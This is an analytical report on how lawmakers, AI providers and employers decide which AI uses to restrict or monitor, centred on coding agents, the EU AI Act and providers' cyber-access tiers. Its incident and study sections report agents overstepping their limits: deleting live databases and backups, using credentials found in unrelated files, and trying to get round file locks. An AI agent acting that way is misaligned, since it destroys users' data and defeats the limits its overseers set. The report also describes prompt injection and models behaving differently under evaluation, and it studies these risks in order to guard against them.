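# Deciding which uses of AI to restrict or monitor: criteria for coding tools and autonomous agents

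## What a rule for restricting AI uses has to decide

Lawmakers decide which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) to forbid, which to allow under supervision and which to leave alone across a whole market. Suppliers of AI models decide this for their customers, and employers decide it for their staff. They all need a criterion, which is a test that separates the uses or actions they will restrict or monitor from the rest. A restriction is a limit that applies in advance, such as a ban or a required approval. Monitoring means reviewing what an AI system does, either as it acts or afterwards, and having a way to intervene.

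Suppose a company gives one coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, three jobs. The first is to fix a failing test on a programmer's laptop. If the agent breaks a file, the programmer loses a few minutes restoring it from the project's saved history.

The next job is to clean up old branches, the parallel copies of the code that people work on separately, in a repository the whole team shares. A wrong guess here deletes colleagues' work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a nearly identical case involving the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on the local machine.

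The last job is to repair a live customer database. In April 2026 a coding agent working for PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports the founder's account that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours.

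The same model could do all three jobs, so a rule based only on the model would treat them alike, even though their possible harms differ widely. On the severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The branch job has no fixed score because the damage depends on whether anyone still has a copy.

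### Agents and developer workflows

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, with limited human direction. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes an agent as at least one generative model plus software that equips the model with tools. A tool call is one action that the agent takes outside its own text, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An agent can therefore delete a file itself, whereas a chatbot that recommends deleting it leaves the deletion to a person. The sequence of steps in one task is called a trajectory.

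A use case is a model used for a stated purpose, with particular users, data and permissions. The three jobs above are use cases of one model at different points in a developer workflow, the route code takes from a programmer's machine to customers. Programmers edit and test code locally, then send their changes to the shared repository. After a colleague reviews the changes, someone deploys them to production, the live system. An agent with enough access can act at every stage.

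Coding agents come up so often partly because so many are in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software through the company's public interface. Software engineering accounted for nearly half, and no other field for more than a few per cent. In a separate study, Anthropic found that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

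A coding agent runs commands in a shell, a text interface that gives direct control of a computer, and it often holds credentials such as passwords and access tokens. It uses the same tools for routine and destructive work. The command that removes a temporary file can also remove a folder of customer records, and the one that publishes a day's work can, with one extra option, overwrite the project's history. A list of permitted tools therefore does little to separate safe jobs from dangerous ones. Whoever applies the rule also has to know what a command acts on and whether anybody authorised it.

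### Measuring the possible harm

Risk, as NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines it, combines the probability of an event with the magnitude of its consequences. The usual shorthand is likelihood times severity. Say the agent deletes the wrong thing once in every 1,000 tasks, whichever job it has. If the mistake costs ten minutes on the laptop, the expected loss is 0.6 seconds per task. If it costs a 30-hour outage on the database, the expected loss is 108 seconds of outage per task, and every customer suffers it at once. The likelihood is identical and the risk differs by a factor of 180 before anyone counts the customers. (An average of this kind is little comfort to a company that could not survive the one outage, which is why organisations also have to settle how much risk they tolerate.)

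Severity depends on two properties of an action. One is blast radius, which is how many systems, records or people one wrong action can affect. It depends heavily on permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

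Reversibility is how completely and easily someone can undo an action. Reversibility is easy to overestimate. PocketOS had a backup, but it was on the same storage volume as the database, so one deletion took both. Small actions can be irreversible too. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four coding products to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three deleted that file.

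Irreversible actions appear to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in the sample as irreversible, which is still about 8,000 calls. That figure is uncertain because a model labeled each call in isolation and often could not tell a live system from a test.

### The range of responses

A ban is the strictest response. It loses all the benefits of the forbidden use, and people may carry on with unapproved tools. Stanford University seems to expect this, since its classification of AI agents, *Know Your Risks*, pairs a list of approved tools with a search for unapproved ones.

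A ban also needs something to enforce it. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the company Replit under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. The agent deleted a live database anyway, Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested written prohibitions more systematically. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model simulate what came next, including a locked file that the task required the agent to edit. With no rule about locked files, three current models tried to get round the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. With a written prohibition, two of the models stopped entirely and the third, Kimi K3, still tried in 13. A written rule can therefore prevent most attempts, but for protecting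 a customer database it is a poor substitute for a lock that the agent has no means of opening.

Limiting who may use a system lets people with the training or the need keep using it. OpenAI, for example, paused internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks after the model behaved in unwanted ways, and later restored access on a limited basis (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). But someone has to check identities and keep the list of approved users current, and an approved user can still give a careless instruction.

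Narrowing the permissions constrains the agent itself. An agent with no access to the live database cannot delete it, even if the model badly misreads the task. But these restrictions take work to maintain. Engineers at Anthropic describe sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for running an agent, as safe but high-maintenance: each new capability needs configuring, and any task that requires the network breaks the isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that if the system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old permission long after it should have expired.

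Requiring approval for each action takes human time and attention, and reviewers become less attentive as requests pile up (approval fatigue). Anthropic opposes any general mandate to approve every action, arguing that it creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells a coding agent and gains from fewer interruptions, but its argument is reasonable. Stanford asks for approval only for actions that are likely to matter, such as spending money, deleting something, changing permissions or writing to people outside the university.

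There is some evidence that asking helps. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on the four products and counted the runs in which the agent exceeded its authority. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, did so in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it. The three more permissive products ranged from 5.4 to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The products also differ in other ways, so asking may not explain the whole gap. The researchers built every scenario around a trap, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary work.

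Live monitoring lets the agent proceed and stops it when something looks wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says it may include alerts for unusual behaviour, logs of actions and outcomes, and a means to interrupt or halt the agent. A person watching the agent would have had nine seconds to save the PocketOS database. In practice, other software does much of the monitoring by reading the agent's tool calls, which takes computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* put the extra computing load of OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20% during development.

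Reviewing logs afterwards is the lightest response and interrupts nobody. It cannot stop a harmful action the first time it happens, so it suits the laptop job far better than the database. Agents also produce long, repetitive logs in which a reviewer can struggle to find the important line. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the agent should have no write access to the logs.

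Approval and live monitoring both depend on a check that can go wrong in two ways. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the check lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it stops. If 20 of 10,000 daily actions are harmful, a check with a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1% lets two harmful actions through and stops the other 18, along with about 100 harmless ones. Most of the actions it stops are therefore harmless. Making the check stricter to catch the last two harmful actions would usually stop even more harmless ones. A ban on a whole use case has the same problem on a larger scale, because it also stops every harmless instance.

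An organisation that wants to permit a use with serious potential for harm can write a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is close to a safety case. It argues that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one of them by the independent evaluator METR. Such work takes expert time, so it is a poor fit for the laptop job.

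### Where the harm comes from

A criterion that works well against one source of harm can be useless against another. In an honest mistake, the agent acts on wrong information, for example by treating a database that customers depend on as a test copy. Labelling the systems clearly or keeping the agent away from the important ones helps prevent this, but vetting the user does not.

An overeager action is a step that an agent takes to help with a task but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In one example from Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. How often agents do this depends on how clearly the user has set the limits. In otherwise identical scenarios, Claude Code's rate of overeager actions rose from 0 to 17.1% when Qu and colleagues removed the part of the prompt that stated what the user had consented to. When Lim and Neo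 simulated users who only asked questions about their code, the three models still changed files in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100, although some edits affected only comments or notes. The models used a colleague's credentials less often, 1 to 6 times in 100. The PocketOS deletion looks like both an overeager action and an honest mistake, since the agent used a token from an unrelated file and acted on a guess.

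In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in a web page, file or message, and the agent obeys it as if it were an instruction. For example, a phishing email could lead an agent that monitors an inbox to download malware. The user has done nothing wrong, and clearer instructions from the user may not help, so it makes more sense to ask what untrusted material the agent reads and what it can do after reading it.

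In misuse, the harm comes from the user. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners imagine a malicious insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Restricting who may use the agent would prevent this, as would checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's.

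The remaining source is misalignment, in which the model pursues a goal of its own. A misaligned agent may issue the same command as an overeager one that is still trying to do what the user wants. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this kind of misalignment in practice, though it evaluates every model for it. Testing cannot fully settle whether a model is misaligned, because models may behave differently under evaluation. Blocking a dangerous action works whatever the motive, which is a strong argument for criteria based on actions and permissions. These criteria work less well when each step looks harmless and only the full sequence does damage.

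Lawmakers, model providers and employers have drawn their lines with seven different tests:

- the field of use, in the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI;
- the user, in the rules that model providers set for their customers;
- a score that combines several factors, in Singapore's framework for agents;
- the combination of access that one agent holds, in Meta's Rule of Two;
- the single action, in Claude Code's auto mode;
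- the system that a change touches, in Amazon's response to a series of outages;
- the capability of the model, in OpenAI's controls on its internal agents.

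## The EU AI Act: risk judged by the field of use

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, the duties attached to an AI system depend mainly on what people use it for. The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine illegal practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. A longer list of uses is "high-risk", meaning lawful but heavily regulated. Most other systems are subject to light transparency duties or none.

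High-risk status is closer to compulsory monitoring than to a ban. The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name) must manage the system's risks, keep logs and documentation, make human oversight possible, and meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) also has duties.

### Two routes into the category

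Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for an AI system to count as high-risk. The first applies to products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk in this way if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and if those laws require a third party to assess the product. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

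The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, treats a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would be dangerous.

The other route depends on the field of use. Annex III of the Act covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a short list of uses, and only those uses are high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain many examples. In education, software that decides who gets a university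 place is on the list, while a chatbot that answers applicants' questions about admission requirements is not.

Having a person make the final decision does not remove a use from the high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that high-risk status already requires human oversight.

### The exceptions, and the rule on profiling

Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system does any one of four limited jobs. The European Commission reads all four narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

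The simplest exception is for narrow procedural tasks. For example, an immigration office can use software to sort visa documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. If the software also ranks documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful", its output involves a judgement about the case and the exception no longer applies.

A system may also improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the wording of a decision or flagging contradictions in it. But if the system produces a substantially different answer, the provider cannot call that an improvement, because the system has redone the work.

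Software that detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, can qualify for an exception too. The standard example is a tool that flags inconsistencies in a teacher's marking. This exception allows more influence than the others, since the comparison may lead someone to change a mark. But a person must have completed the original assessment, and nobody may change it based on the software's output without a proper human review.

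The last exception covers preparatory tasks, such as indexing files or finding the legal provisions a benefits officer will need, but not recommending what the officer should decide.

None of the four exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. A customs system that scores shipping containers does not profile anybody, because it evaluates goods. The Commission also gives the less obvious example of software that compares hiring decisions with a company's past pattern. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it profiles them and stays high-risk, even though it might otherwise qualify for the third exception.

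Providers make this assessment themselves. They have to write it down and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment, overrule it and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. This is a weaker check than approval in advance, because a provider has an interest in finding that an exception applies and an authority may not look until something has gone wrong.

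### The factors behind the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within limits. Under Article 7, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and it must pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as great as the uses already listed. To judge that risk, the Commission has to weigh eleven factors set out in Article 7(2):

- the system's intended purpose;
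- how widely people use it, or are likely to;
- the kind and amount of data it processes;
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it;
- the harm it has already caused, or the concerns it has raised;
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- how far those people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot opt out;
- whether they are vulnerable, or have much less power than the deployer;
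- how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome;
- the likely benefits;
- how well existing law already prevents the harm or offers redress.

Many of the Act's criteria resemble those in the earlier examples. Severity and the number of people affected together come close to blast radius. Reversibility is also a criterion, though the Act never counts harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Anthropic's severity scale and Stanford's approval rule use similar criteria, and under Singapore's framework for agents, organisations weigh such factors themselves.

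In the EU, lawmakers and the Commission assess risk once for a whole class of uses, and a company then looks up the result. A provider can therefore classify a product before selling it, and a job applicant's protection does not depend on how risky the employer believes its own software to be. But the classification does not account for the details of a particular deployment. A recruitment agent that can only suggest a ranking is in the same category as one that can also send the rejection letters, although the second can do more damage before anyone notices.

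The Commission also cannot add coding agents as a group, however much damage they do, because software development is not one of the eight areas. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would have to amend the Act. The omission has some logic, since the Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company whose database is deleted by an agent loses mostly money and time. But an agent like the one at PocketOS would look risky under several of the Article 7(2) factors, because it acted alone and the customers had no say.

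### The draft guidelines and the postponement

The Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI were due on 2 February 2026, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. A consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* from Secure Privacy, a compliance firm. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by 5 December 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national regulators will probably start from them.

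The rules have also been delayed. The duties for Annex III uses were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. In the July amendments, the European Parliament and Council moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which set out how providers can comply in practice. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had since appeared. An employer that uses an AI agent to rank applicants today therefore has a high-risk system, but none of the duties for that category will apply until December 2027.

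Much of the draft depends on "intended purpose", the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This is usually clear for a specialised product but not for a general-purpose agent, which can write code, summarise contracts or sift job applications. If the provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service will not be enough if the advertising shows the agent screening CVs. Model providers therefore have a legal reason, among others, to publish their own lists of high-risk uses.

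The draft contains little about agents specifically. Its main point is that the European Commission will judge linked components together when they serve a single high-risk purpose. For example, in a recruitment system made of four agents, one might convert CVs to plain text, another extract the qualifications, a third compare them with the job description, and the fourth book interviews. The first would qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own, but together the four influence who gets an interview, so the provider cannot use an exception for any of them. This sensibly addresses the weakness of rules that judge each step separately.

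### Three agents compared

A coding agent with access to a company's live customer database is not high-risk under the Act, because its purpose is to write and run software, which Annex III does not cover, and the database is not a regulated product. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about coding agents in general in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They find that the Act's transparency rules apply, and that a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, applies if the code goes into products with digital elements. The AI Act's high-risk rules do not require the company to restrict the agent, but it may choose to, and the PocketOS case suggests that it should.

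The answer would be much the same if the company ran a large cloud service. Cloud computing can count as critical digital infrastructure, but the listed use covers only safety components. For digital infrastructure, the Commission counts only components that protect people or property from physical harm. An agent that could wipe every customer's records in a data centre is therefore probably not high-risk, although a system that controls the fire alarms there is.

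The same model is high-risk when it ranks job applications, because evaluating candidates is on the employment list. No exception can apply, since ranking people by their suitability is profiling. The European Commission specifically includes tools whose rankings recruiters can override, because a ranking that serves as the main input still shapes the decision. The exception for narrow procedural tasks covers an agent that writes a job advert from qualifications chosen by a recruiter. The provider loses that exception if the agent decides which qualifications the job needs, because that choice affects who can succeed.

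The model, its tools and its tendency to overstep could be identical in these two cases. Nannini and colleagues argue that most agents share one basic design, so their legal treatment depends on the field in which an agent works, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect. This seems right for recruitment, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked them last and cannot recover the lost chance.

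The third agent changes software in the safety system of a power grid, for example the code that disconnects an overloaded line. Supplying electricity is on the critical infrastructure list, so the agent can count as high-risk if it meets two conditions. According to the European Commission, its user must be an operator that a member state has officially designated as critical. The agent must also be a safety component, for example because it controls or supervises another system that performs a safety function.

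An agent that runs inside the control system and adjusts the protection code as conditions change meets that description, so at a designated operator it is high-risk. The classification is less clear for an agent that writes a patch on a separate test machine, which engineers then check and install. The Commission looks for a protective function that the AI system itself performs, and this agent's function is to write software, which suggests that it is not high-risk. But under the July amendments a component also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, as a bad patch could. None of the Commission's power-grid examples settles whether a tool that helps to build a safety system is a component of it. An operator would be wise to treat the agent as high-risk if it can install its own changes.

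### How often the answer is unclear

The grid case is not unusual, as some of the European Commission's examples are hard to tell apart. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk when it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdown, but not when it flags anomalies for a human operator to check. In many control rooms, the same software would do both. The Commission also does not count a system that forecasts grid imbalances as high-risk. It accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the electricity supply, but considers the link to harm indirect. That example may need to be reconsidered, because the draft came out two months before the amended rules on safety components.

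An early test suggests that such doubts are common. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies for its study *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems in the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

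The study used the bill rather than the final text, so 40% is not an estimate of today's uncertainty. The final exceptions and the draft guidelines resolve some of the doubtful cases, especially in employment. They probably do less for critical infrastructure, where classification depends largely on how directly a system protects people. A category rule is supposed to save companies from assessing each system from scratch, but it saves much less work if two in five systems need legal advice first.

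### Agents whose tools change after deployment

Providers classify a system by its intended purpose before they sell it or put it into service. An agent can change substantially after that, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company buys an agent to answer staff questions about holiday rules. Six months later, an administrator connects it to the applicant database and asks it whom to interview. Nannini and colleagues describe a body of legal scholarship that had already identified this weakness. According to this work, the Act assumes a distinct product with a stable level of risk and fixed roles for the companies involved, and agents strain all of these assumptions.

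The law does cover the holiday-rules agent. If the supplier sold it as an all-purpose personnel assistant and never excluded recruitment, recruitment was a foreseeable use and part of the intended purpose from the start, so the supplier should have treated the agent as high-risk. If the supplier did exclude recruitment, Article 25 applies, and a company that changes the system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help by sharing documentation and technical access, but the Act exempts a supplier that clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The company could then have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to fulfil them.

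Both rules depend on someone noticing the change. The administrator who connected the database may not know that a new setting has made the employer a provider under EU law.

Neither rule helps when a new tool makes an agent more dangerous without moving it into a listed use. If a coding agent gains write access to a live database, its purpose is still to write software. It is still not high-risk, so Article 25 does not apply. The PocketOS agent did not need an administrator to extend its access. The objection to classifying by purpose seems correct for agents of this kind.

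Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its provider cannot trace how its behaviour shifts over time. They advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A deployer that kept such an inventory up to date would also see when a coding agent had gained access to a live database, which the agent's classification under the Act would not reveal.

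## Model providers' rules: risk judged by the use and the user

Companies that supply AI models can restrict uses that the law allows. They write the limits into their terms, change them with a few weeks' notice and cut off customers who break them. New versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms took effect in November 2026. Both companies sort most uses by field, as the AI Act does, but for computer security they also consider who is asking.

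### Anthropic's high-risk uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. It bans some uses for every customer, such as developing weapons or breaking into computer systems without permission. It allows high-risk uses under extra conditions. A use is high-risk if the model makes a recommendation about a specific person in one of eleven areas: law, medicine, personal finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and professional credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and disputes.

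Several of these areas are also on the AI Act's list, but the rules differ on police work. The EU treats many law enforcement uses as high-risk but lawful, while Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest or prosecute. Anthropic may agree to different terms with some government customers.

A qualified person must review each high-risk recommendation before anyone relies or acts on it, and must have the authority to change it. The reviewer needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one. The customer must also tell the person concerned that AI produced the recommendation. An employer that uses Claude to rank job applicants therefore needs someone who understands hiring to check the ranking before rejecting anyone. These conditions already apply, while the AI Act's duties for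 the same system do not yet.

The exemptions cover work that relates to a recommendation but does not make one. A customer can use the model to explain what a law says, to help a patient understand a diagnosis a doctor has given, or to carry out a decision a person has already made. Some decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim in full, also need no human review, though a partial payment still does. That seems sensible, since a mistaken payment costs the insurer money and leaves the claimant no worse off.

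In 2025 Anthropic limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs and excluded dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses the models for a high-risk recommendation, so an employer can no longer argue that its screening tool is exempt because it is internal software.

Anthropic sets separate conditions for machines that act on a model's output without human approval and could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or stay in a safe state if it loses its connection, and something other than the model must enforce limits such as maximum speed, force or voltage. This last condition is probably the most valuable, because the limits still hold if the model completely misunderstands the situation.

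Code that a qualified person reviews before it runs on equipment is exempt from the high-risk rules. This exemption is clearer about the power-grid agent than the European Commission's draft guidelines are. The high-risk rules don't cover an agent that writes a patch for engineers to check, but they probably cover one that adjusts the protection system by itself.

Anthropic says little about agents specifically. Customers are responsible for making sure their agents comply with the policy, including when the agents use tools, browsers and connected systems. The policy doesn't limit how much access an agent may have or specify which commands need approval. The PocketOS agent would not have been high-risk under these rules either, because deleting a company's live database is neither a recommendation about an individual nor a physical action.

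### How OpenAI's rules differ

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) ban automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, law, migration, critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests.

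OpenAI counts transactions, submissions and "other steps" as actions, which suits agents better than Anthropic's focus on recommendations. For example, an agent that submits someone's benefits claim takes a step that matters to that person without recommending anything. Because the rule also covers critical infrastructure, an agent could break it by changing a grid operator's software, even if it moved no machinery itself.

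On most other points OpenAI is less specific. It does not define who counts as a reviewer or list exemptions, and its policy has no general duty to tell people that AI was involved in a decision about them. The exception is tools that offer tailored advice that requires a licence. A licensed professional must be involved, and nobody may suggest that the AI itself holds credentials. OpenAI gives the sensitive areas only as examples, so a customer cannot assume that an unlisted area is safe. It requires its own review and approval for law enforcement and national security uses, whereas Anthropic prohibits them by default.

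Both companies enforce their rules mainly by monitoring. OpenAI used to review customers' applications before launch, but in November 2022 it dropped the requirement to register them and turned to a mix of automated and manual checks. These checks can detect someone asking for malicious software, but not easily whether a recruiter read a ranking of candidates before rejecting those at the bottom. The rules on human review therefore depend heavily on customers' honesty, though they give a provider grounds to close an account.

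### Why the use cannot settle security work

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner never intended, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and they often write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real or that a fix works. Attackers do the same work for a different purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone preparing an attack.

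Anthropic's policy allows searching a system for vulnerabilities only with the owner's permission. But that permission is usually in a contract or an email that the model has no access to, and an attacker can claim to have it. Refusing all such requests would protect the attacker's targets but leave defenders without help. Providers have responded by finding out more about the user.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

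Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (April 2026) that it had no plans to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. It gave access for defensive work to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

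The reason was that Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

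Anthropic chose these examples and had a commercial interest in impressing people. But the developers of all three programs have since patched the flaws, and independent evidence supports the general claim. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute has seen on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the case for giving the software industry time to prepare.

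In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements. A successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In effect, Anthropic chose users by how much harm an attack on their software could do. That is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, but it gives small software companies and independent researchers the lowest priority.

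Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It called this problem a major challenge, but a week later it released Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that Fable 5 blocks some high-risk security and biology requests and passes them to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

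### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI released its models more widely and varied what they would refuse. It started the Trusted Access programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the model's safety documentation, OpenAI treated it as the first to have "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out. As a precaution, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers (programs that label requests automatically) looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk requests to the weaker GPT-5.2. Customers who verified their identity would face fewer of these restrictions.

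In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, as announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse security work less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying the users who get the most sensitive capabilities.

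OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the different access levels with a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner that detects affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to test it on. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, the model refuses again. GPT-5.5-Cyber instead writes a program for attacking live targets and tests it on the practice server. OpenAI picked these exchanges to illustrate its intentions, so they don't show how consistently the levels work.

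OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and did not intend it to be much more capable. Vetted customers therefore gained permission to use skills that the public model already had, whereas the first Glasswing partners received a model that nobody else could use. Under OpenAI's approach, the public model's safety depends on classifiers and refusals that attackers can keep trying to get around.

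### Access in late 2026

The two approaches have since moved closer together, because Anthropic now mostly restricts the permission too. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

After Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, the US government issued an export control directive that suspended all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* described plans to build the model into existing security tools and to widen individual access.

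On 6 October Anthropic opened three levels of access to applicants and moved the Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

| Level | Who may apply | Work it allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming vulnerabilities | None by default | Two days |
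| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals must verify their identity with a government-issued photo ID, and businesses with their registration details. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. It must also show that it does red-team work, for example through staff with recognised certificates or a redacted report from an earlier test. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

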